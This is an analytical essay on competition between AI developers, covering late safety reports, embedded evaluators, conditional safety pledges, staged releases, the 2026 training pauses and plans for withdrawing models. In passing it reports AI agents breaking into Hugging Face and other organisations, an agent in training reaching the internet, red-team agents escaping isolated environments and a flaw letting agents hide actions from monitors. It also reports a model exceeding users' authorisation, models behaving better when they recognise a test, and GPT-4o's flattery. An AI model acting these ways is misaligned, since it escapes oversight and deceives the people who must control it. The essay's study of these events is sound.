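Some public reports came late as well. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its safety report in August. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in March 2025, about three weeks before it published a rather thin model card. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its model card in August. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 because, it said, the model wasn't a frontier model. A company may have finished its tests on time and only been slow to write them up. But customers now move to new models within months, so a report that arrives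 six or twelve weeks late reaches many of them after they have started building on the model.

### Are shorter tests weaker?

A test that once took a team of experts a month may now run overnight, so calendar time is a poor measure of effort. OpenAI makes this argument in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also says that it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and needs tests that keep up. Under the stopping rule described earlier, doubling the speed at which tests remove risk shortens the best testing time for the firm with a close rival from 3.7 to 3.2 weeks and halves the risk at release. Extra pressure from a rival also shortens testing but raises the risk. Outsiders who know only that testing has become shorter can't tell whether tests got faster or pressure increased.

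Automation helps most when developers already know what to test for. OpenAI describes its automated tests as proxies for dangerous abilities, and treats the abilities found in any single round of testing as the minimum a model can do. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering shows how proxies can fail. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in trials with users, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later conceded that it should have listened to them. More time for testing would not have helped, because the company already had the warning and gave it too little weight.

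Frequent testing can leave teams less time to improve their tests. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment of its models every three months. In October 2024 the company changed this to every six months, or sooner after a large increase in training, saying the three-month schedule had pushed its teams to run tests often instead of improving them. This explanation may be self-serving, since the company was relaxing its own rule, but quarterly deadlines commonly cause the same problem in other organisations.

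More testing time also can't stop a model from recognising a test. Apollo lists this among the main limits of testing finished models, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use. In that case, the evaluator needs to see how the developer trained the model and what the model did in ordinary work.

### Checks before the final week

Apollo argues that even perfect tests of a finished model could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI's agents carried it out much earlier in development. It proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do the work itself, but its point about timing is still valid.

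In September, Amodei promised such access at Anthropic, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic plans three levels of access:

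| Level | What evaluators can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, on chemical and biological weapons) | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval; Anthropic can black out some details, and evaluators can object publicly |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what employees see | Much the same as the second level |

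Reuters reported, partly from unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, but says it can't veto METR's findings about risks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company presents the arrangement as a way to be accountable for decisions whose details it can't make public.

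On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also notes that OpenAI described the agreements as fulfilling the weaker White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

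OpenAI has also moved some of its safety checks earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, it argued that developers should have to document the risks before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. By November it required a safety review before a model could go from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI admits in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases. This is the company's own account, written after an embarrassing accident, but it is evidence against the idea that competition always shortens safety checks. An accident leads a company to expect more harm from the next one, and for a time that can outweigh its fear of a rival.

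### Rules that depend on what rivals do

A company that can't meet a safety rule in time can also change the rule. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models, so that it no longer required protecting their weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. Anthropic said that the danger at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. That may be right, and the company published the change, but outsiders can't know whether it would have reached the same view if it had not been about to release a model.

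Some rules go further and name competitors' conduct as a reason for change. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contains the clause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The company still rated Astra under the existing version on September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

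Google DeepMind takes a similar position in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommends some protections to the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company adopted them, and says its own adoption may depend on what other companies do.

Anthropic made the largest change. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, in words quoted by PC Gamer. The pledge was never quite unconditional, since earlier versions allowed Anthropic to revise its requirements if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed it. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others, such as keeping its existing protections against biological weapons, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its promises to delay depend on its competitors:

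| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has the lead |
| All close rivals can make such a case | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
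| A close rival has weak protection | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider pausing" |

The first two promises apply only to models that pass a very high threshold. The model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress must have doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. If Anthropic decides to go ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks anyway, its board and the trust that appoints most of the board must both approve, which is more than the ordinary procedure requires. But in the situation that people worry about most in a race, described in the last row, the decision rests on the company's judgement.

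### How two companies can lower their standards together

Two hypothetical companies, Alpha and Beta, each require their safeguards to block 95 percent of dangerous requests. Each may lower its requirement if the other's safeguards are worse, as long as its own remain better. Each has designed its safeguards with its own tests in mind, so any safeguard scores five points lower on the other company's tests.

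1. Alpha tests Beta's model and finds that it blocks 90 percent. Alpha lowers its own requirement to 92, which is still better.
2. Beta now tests Alpha's model and measures 87 percent. It lowers its requirement to 89.
3. Alpha measures Beta at 84 percent and lowers its requirement to 86.
4. Beta measures Alpha at 81 percent and lowers its requirement to 83.

In Alpha's own tests, Alpha now lets through 14 percent of dangerous requests and Beta lets through 17 percent, up from 5 percent for both. Neither has broken its rules, and each can produce honest results showing that it is the safer one. If both had used the same accurate test, the decline could not have started, because neither would have found the other worse. The cause is much the same as in Tan's model, where two labs both rush because each believes it is the more careful one.

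OpenAI's other conditions make this harder in practice. It has to announce each reduction, which would draw attention by the second or third step. It also has to judge that the overall risk won't meaningfully rise, but a company that considers each step separately might find every one small.

A promise like Anthropic's can fail faster, even if all the measurements are correct. Suppose two developers, Alpha and Beta, both promise to delay when they have a clear lead, and making a powerful model safe takes four months. If Alpha is a year ahead, it has to wait. If it is only three weeks ahead, neither has a clear lead, so both may go ahead at once. The top place on Epoch AI's index changes hands so often that a developer today might never consider its lead significant enough for the promise to apply.

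Conditional promises can also help maintain standards. Anthropic's second commitment would require it to be careful if every close rival were visibly careful, which resembles the cooperative half of the restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. This works only if companies know how safe their rivals are, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

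OpenAI proposed a partial solution in November 2026, under which developers would agree on capability thresholds and prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each one. Capability would be measured partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also can't verify the figures that OpenAI has published. And because perplexity is a measure of capability, it would show when a company needs stronger safeguards but not whether it has them.

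### The argument over a lone pause

Anthropic defends its policy change by saying that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made no sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the head of Google DeepMind has also doubted that any one company could slow down without regulation.

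OpenAI made a related argument after its own pause in September 2026. It said the pause had made it lose ground to competitors, and that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind (reported in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

These worries are reasonable, but they don't show that a lone pause is pointless. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down by itself still lowers the chance of catastrophe, though by far less than a common rule would. The argument against pausing alone is also more convincing for a pause without an end date than for a delay of a few weeks, which wouldn't necessarily make a company fall behind the frontier. Any developer that sincerely believes it is the careful one can make the same argument. When Anthropic changed the policy, it wrote that the situation it fears had "not yet arisen".

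Critics object mainly that a company's own judgement has replaced a rule. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic has basically given up hard barriers to release and will now rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He credits the company for honesty because he thinks withdrawing a commitment openly is better than breaking it quietly or changing it just before a launch. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly describes OpenAI's framework as not much of a commitment, and raises concerns about where the company set its thresholds, especially for hacking.

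I think the critics are right about what Anthropic gave up.

A fixed rule is most useful when the people who wrote it are under pressure to make an exception. Under the new policy, Anthropic does not promise to delay when that pressure comes from a careless rival. How much was lost by replacing the old pledge depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it once doing so put the company at a disadvantage. The company could always have revised the pledge, so it may have been weaker than it looked.

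### A race to the top?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. In what it calls a "race to the top", one company adopts a good safety practice and gains a better reputation with customers, staff or governments, which gives others a reason to copy it.

The best-documented example of copying is the safety framework itself. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. The frameworks also served as a basis for laws in California and New York and for the European Union's AI Act. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced separate reports on a model's dangerous capabilities and on its safeguards. OpenAI adopted the same pair of reports six months later and acknowledged in a footnote that they paralleled Anthropic's policy.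 It also credited Meta's framework for some of its criteria.

Competition was not the only reason these frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 companies to promise to publish them, and several did so only afterwards. Copying a type of report is also much easier than delaying a product. The promise of embedded evaluators spread faster, within a day, but OpenAI's first agreements gave outsiders less than Altman had pledged.

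Anthropic has tried to make the race to the top a rule by committing to match a rival's better safeguards. The commitment can cover expensive measures, as long as Anthropic could adopt them for about what the rival pays. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to Constantin. If it proved significantly better than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to make a serious effort to catch up, but it could keep releasing models in the meantime.

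## Delays, limited releases and pauses

A developer that is unsure whether a new model is safe can hold it back, release it to a few chosen users, or stop training it. Each of these options costs money and may let a rival get ahead. Whether one is worthwhile depends on what the developer can learn in the meantime and how hard it would be to withdraw the model later.

### When waiting pays

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), using the example of a piece of wilderness that someone might build on. People who build can't restore the land if they later learn it was worth more untouched, but people who leave it alone can still build if they learn the opposite. Leaving it alone therefore has an extra value, called an option value, as long as people expect to learn something before they next have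 to decide, even if they don't mind taking risks.

The same argument applies to releasing an AI model. In this invented example, a model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods and has a 20 percent chance of causing a harm of 100 in period two. At the start of period two, everyone learns whether the harm is coming, and the developer can still prevent it by withdrawing the model at a cost of K.

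1. If the developer releases now, it gets 10 in period one. In period two it has an 80 percent chance of another 10 and a 20 percent chance of having to pay K. The release is worth 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2K = 18 − 0.2K.
2. If it waits, it gets nothing in period one and releases in period two only if the model is harmless. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8.
3. The two choices are equal when 18 − 0.2K = 8, which gives K = 50. If withdrawal costs more than that, waiting is better.
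4. If K is above 90, withdrawing the model costs more than putting up with the harm (100, less the benefit of 10). The developer leaves the model in use, and releasing now is worth 0 on average.

The risk does not depend on K, so a developer that expects customers to build heavily on a model has a reason to wait before any of them has started.

Competition weakens that reason. If a rival would take half the market while the developer waits, waiting is worth only 4, and it is the better choice only if K exceeds 70. A developer that bears only a fifth of the harm and of the withdrawal cost would never wait, because releasing now is worth at least 16 to it.

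Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied the same choice for a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, a new technology raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous, and some industries that adopt it may be unable to stop using it. The longer it goes without a disaster, the safer it probably is. They find that society should adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. They also find that firms adopt too quickly when they don't bear all the damage.

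### Learning by releasing

The example so far assumes that the developer can learn about the harm without releasing the model. If only public use can reveal the harm, waiting is worth 0. The developer would know no more in period two than it does now, and releasing the model then would be worth 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10, so it would never release it. Releasing now is better than waiting for any K below 90.

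A small release can be better still. Suppose the developer gives the model to a tenth of its customers in period one. It gets a tenth of the benefit and, if the model turns out to be harmful, bears a tenth of the withdrawal cost. The small release is worth 1 + 8 − 0.02K = 9 − 0.02K, which exceeds the value of a full release when K is above 50. At K = 80, the small release is worth 7.4 and the full one is worth 2.

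OpenAI calls its version of this approach iterative deployment. Because it worried about misuse, it released the language model GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest version. In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it now expects a series of systems rather than one sudden leap to very powerful AI, and that it expects to learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

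The best evidence for iterative deployment is that real use has repeatedly revealed problems that developers missed. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reported that people were using its models for spam about dubious medical products and for racist role-play, although it had worried more about political disinformation. More recently, outsiders found the flattery in GPT-4o's 2025 update and a way around Fable 5's safeguards within days of release.

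But a small release helps only if it is likely to reveal the harm. Let d be the chance that a trial with a tenth of customers exposes a harmful model. If the developer expands after every trial that goes well, the expansion is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × (1 − d) × 90 on average, which is positive only if d is above about 56 percent. A trial might easily catch rude or useless answers that often. It is much less likely to catch a harm that takes years to develop, or one that needs a rare and skilled criminal who isn't among the first customers.

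A limited release is easier to reverse only if it stays limited, and copying can prevent that. In August 2019, two graduate students at Brown University published their own copy of the largest GPT-2 model, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. A limited release can show rivals what is possible just as a full one does, so withdrawing it may undo much less of the model's effect than the release's small size would suggest.

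The developer also needs time to learn from one release before the next. OpenAI discovered how attached some people had become to GPT-4o only in August 2025, more than a year after releasing it, and by then many of them depended on it. Trials also raise an ethical objection, because they may harm people who never agreed to take part. OpenAI also earns money from the releases that its theory of iterative deployment recommends. These objections do not refute the evidence that use reveals faults, but they make the theory a much better argument for releasing to a few people and watching them carefully than for releasing quickly to everyone.

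### Holding Claude back in 2022

Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022. It kept the model for safety research and didn't release it to the public until March 2023. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. By then, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and won attention that might have gone to Anthropic.

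*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, interprets this delay as a costly signal. Anyone can claim to be careful, so a claim is more believable if the company making it gives something up. By waiting until another company had a similar product on the market, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have encouraged. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and the New York Times reported that Altman objected to the paper's description of OpenAI.

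Anthropic did lose something by delaying its release, but the delay was a poor signal of restraint while it lasted. Few outsiders knew that Anthropic had a finished chatbot, so OpenAI could hardly respond. The delay also didn't prevent a rush for long, since ChatGPT started one anyway.

A much shorter delay, in February 2025, worked better. Safety staff warned Amodei that Anthropic's upcoming model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, might help people make biological weapons. He gave them time to test it, although competitors were preparing releases and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late (Infobae, *El dilema de Anthropic*, 2025, based on Bloomberg's reporting). Waiting helps most in cases like this, where a few days of testing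 can answer the safety question.

### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos models from February to June 2026, until it had better safeguards against hacking. From April, a small group of partners could use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. Amodei listed the delay as one of nine decisions that he said cost Anthropic sales but made AI safer, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026).

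Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, model this kind of release. A laboratory decides how many weeks a defender can use a new model before an attacker gets it too. The defender and the attacker then work on the same software flaws:

1. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. Users then take about nine weeks to install it everywhere.
2. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to see what the flaw was.
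3. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises its chance of success.
4. The laboratory chooses the head start that prevents the most damage after subtracting its own cost of delay.

To estimate the chances of success, Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to five copies of GPT-5.1, each with instructions to answer as a different kind of security expert. With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker who knows about a flaw has a 26 percent chance of writing an exploit each week, compared with 14 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. The average time for a step is one divided by its weekly chance, so adding up the steps gives these times for a single flaw:

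| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker's exploit is ready | Defender's patch is out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to attackers and defenders at the same time speeds up attackers more, because an exploit takes fewer steps than a patch. Defenders gain an advantage only if they get the model first. In the main calculation, which assumes two software flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, and it reduces attacks by about a fifth compared with releasing to everyone at once. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

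The finding that a head start helps seems more reliable than the estimate of how long it should last. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they picked a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. In their model, the laboratory cares about all the damage to the defender, which a real company might not. The model also has no rival laboratories, although in practice the head start ends when anyone else offers attackers the same ability.

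Limiting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders a useful but limited head start. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. But an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. By October, about six months after the announcement, Anthropic said that the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. Anthropic therefore couldn't have given defenders much longer even if it had never released Mythos more widely.

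OpenAI limited what the public version of GPT-6 Astra can do more than it delayed the release. It began the rollout on September 3 with a limited set of organisations and planned to include paying ChatGPT users within days. But the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI kept the full abilities for a small group of testers. Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, announced on September 30, according to 9to5Google. Restricting an ability costs a company less than holding back the whole model, since most customers never need that ability. But it protects people only as long as users can't jailbreak the model, a risk that withholding access avoids.

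### The pauses of 2026

After the summer's accidents, developers also began to interrupt work on models that weren't yet on sale:

| Developer and month | What led up to it | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run until August 28 |
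| Anthropic, August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Outside hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training of its most capable models, and their internal use with tools | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority in tests | The model's public release, planned for October | For good; GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November |
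| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Its detection of misuse wasn't good enough | General release of new frontier models | Until detection improves |

#### OpenAI in August

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then reviewed its projects one at a time to decide which could resume. A two-week pause in reinforcement learning gave staff time to attack their own research systems and extend their monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

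Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during the pause. OpenAI says the changes caused great cost and delay to its research but gives no figure. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who told reporters on the day of the announcement that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance. OpenAI began to roll out GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run.

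OpenAI's rivals had similar problems. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found three break-ins by Claude. A month later, it described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security. But other companies kept releasing models. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12.

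#### OpenAI in September

On September 20, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other work with its most capable models. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that none of these routes was one that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors".

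One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, so the pause also helped people outside OpenAI. OpenAI resumed training on October 1. It didn't announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On October 22, METR and the research group Redwood published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

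Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, two days after the incident. It had almost certainly planned the release before the incident, but the timing helps explain why OpenAI complained, as Anews reported, that the pause had weakened its competitive position.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra went further than its pauses because it kept an upgrade from customers. The Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI would not release the model as planned in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what users had authorised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI's researchers raised the safety concerns.

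GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers seem to have waited only a month or so longer for an upgrade. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, but not how badly it did in the tests or whether GPT-6.2 fully fixed the fault.

#### Anthropic in November

Anthropic's delay is the only pause in the table that the company says followed neither an incident nor a failed test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers need to slow down, but that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Anthropic is using the six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security and to set up computing systems that better protect its weights from theft (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by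 January.

Anthropic also introduced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes this as a small step towards preventing AI from building better versions of itself without human guidance. Safety research is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking that the company waits the 14 days.

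METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast at well-specified tasks as they had been a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that is right, a complete stop of six weeks would now give up as much progress as twelve weeks would have then. But Anthropic postponed only pretraining, the long first stage of building a new model, and could still improve its existing models through later training.

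That is also why some readers doubted the announcement. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a trick. The October prospectus had also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. So Anthropic very likely did move a training run, but outsiders never saw the original schedule and can't tell how much the move changed. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic are probably in the best position to find out.

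The hold on general releases is easier to observe but leaves companies considerable leeway. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals.

### Why training stopped while sales continued

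These cases show that developers can pause or delay work on their models despite competition. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in two months, and Anthropic delayed its next model while several rivals were close behind. Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay, since its shares closed up 15.9 percent the day it was announced.

But nearly all of the interrupted work involved models that had no customers yet. In terms of the two-period example, K was close to zero, so the developer faced only the cost of delay. Even GPT-6.1 Astra had no outside users who would have had to change their software. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether OpenAI or Anthropic would voluntarily switch off a model that thousands of businesses use. In June, Anthropic refused to switch off Fable 5 until the government ordered it to, although it also thought the danger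 was too small to justify a withdrawal.

Products could keep coming out during the pauses because a company can release a model it has already trained while the next one waits. A delay in pretraining may not affect customers for many months. For Anthropic, any effect would probably come some time in 2027. If the delay makes its next major model late, the company will lose sales. But if further training of existing models fills the gap, customers may hardly notice.

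Each pause could achieve less because developers did not coordinate. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause some of its work and tell other developers. They would pause related work too, and all of them would resume only after analysing the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The response to OpenAI's disclosure in the summer of 2026 slightly resembled this scheme, since several companies examined their own models, but each decided for itself what to stop and when to start again. The scheme would not have helped Anthropic in November, because no failed evaluation had prompted its delay, so rivals would have had no duty to join it.

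## Fallback plans, contracts and laws that make withdrawal possible

Pausing a training run leaves customers with the models they already have. Taking away a model they use is harder, and most of what makes it easier has to exist before anything goes wrong. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, worked out what the developer of a hosted model would need. They describe five kinds of response, which a developer can combine:

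| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limit some users | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only an approved list of customers |
| Limit how much people use the model | Cap the number of requests per hour |
| Limit abilities or features | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can take in, stop users from retraining it |
| Limit purposes | Forbid high-stakes uses, cut the model off from the web and other tools |
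| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power, or destroy the model |

The smaller responses are less disruptive because most customers can keep working, but the developer must be able to tell dangerous use from other use. In June 2026, Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from Americans, so an order concerning foreign users led to everyone losing access to Fable 5. The suspension ended with a new classifier that limited what the model could do.

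### What a developer has to prepare

In one of O'Brien and colleagues' examples, the company learns that someone has used its model to design a dangerous pathogen. It keeps the model running for an approved list of safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous model until it has fixed the problem. Combined with ordinary practice in running large software services, their advice comes to roughly this:

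1. The developer decides in advance what evidence will trigger a response and who can order it. Filters can act automatically, because a person would be too slow to stop a dangerous answer.
2. It keeps the older model running and sends it a small share of everyday traffic, so that staff know it still works.
3. It agrees with customers such as hospitals on what they will fall back on, and writes its right to restrict the model into their contracts.
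4. When the trigger comes, it helps safety-critical customers to switch first, then moves the others in stages and watches for new faults.
5. It tells customers, the authorities and any other developer whose model may have the same problem.
6. It brings the model back only after testing the repair, perhaps with outsiders checking.

The chips that ran the withdrawn model can usually run the older one, so the developer doesn't need to keep a second set idle, but switching back takes time. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o's flattering update, although the previous version was only days old. The older model may have the same fault, in which case the developer has to go back further or shut down both.

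Cloud companies complicate step 4. Amazon and Google sold nearly half of Anthropic's output in 2025, so a shutdown also has to cover the services they run. Practicing a shutdown would reveal any services the plan had missed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop a system is only a claim until somebody has used it or tested it under independent observation. It also argues that the person who can give the order should be publicly named.

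Early withdrawals needed little help from fallback plans, contracts or laws. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues point out that few products depended on either, and they worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw a model once many products depend on it.

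### Retirement policies

OpenAI and Anthropic both have routines for retiring old models, but these are for planned changes. Anthropic's policy promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI publishes a shutdown date and a suggested replacement for each model it offers to developers. Its notice to developers has ranged from three months for a preview of GPT-4.5 in 2025 to a year for a version of GPT-4 that could handle long texts. OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two weeks' notice before removing GPT-4o from the menu in February 2026.

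Advance notice makes withdrawal less disruptive because customers can test the replacement while the old model still works, but in an emergency there may be no time to give it. Regular retirement can make an emergency worse, since each retired model is one fewer to fall back on. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore be brought back, but someone would first have to find chips for it, get it working with current software and check that its old safeguards still hold against new attacks. A simple improvement would be to keep each model running until its successor has been in wide use for several months.

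### What customers can do

After the June suspension, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every place where their software could call a frontier model, including through outside services that might keep sending requests to a suspended model. It also warned that switching to a substitute may need its own review, because promises to customers, data rules or industry regulations may not allow it. A company that does this work in advance can switch in hours.

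The insurance company from the earlier example could send a hundred old claims to a second supplier's model each month and compare the answers. It would also keep a set of prompts for each model and signed contracts with both suppliers. Its gateway could then reroute new claims as soon as the main model became unavailable. Without the monthly test, automatic rerouting might do more damage than an outage, because an untested model could approve payments it shouldn't.

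Contracts are harder to get right. The insurer would like compensation if its supplier suspends the model, but a developer that owes compensation to thousands of customers has another reason to leave a dangerous model running. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a clause that protects the developer when it restricts a model for safety, but the developer could then call any outage a safety measure. A reasonable compromise might refund fees for service the customer didn't receive, exclude compensation for wider business losses, and require the developer to explain the danger to an independent assessor afterwards. The contract should also let the customer take its files and records elsewhere.

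Having people continue to do some of the work is the most expensive precaution, but it may cost less than it sounds. In the earlier example, the model cost $50,000 a month and replaced twenty people who would have cost $160,000. If the insurer keeps two of them reading claims from beginning to end, it spends $16,000 of the $110,000 it saves each month. Two people can't handle all the claims, but they can deal with the most urgent tenth and train others if the outage lasts.

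### When every substitute fails at once

A second supplier helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance per year of a long suspension, independent of the others. A customer then has at most a 0.25 percent chance of losing two suppliers at once, or about 0.01 percent for three. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a single order or flaw removes every comparable model, the customer's total risk is about 1.25 percent with two suppliers and 1.01 percent with three, and more suppliers would barely reduce it.

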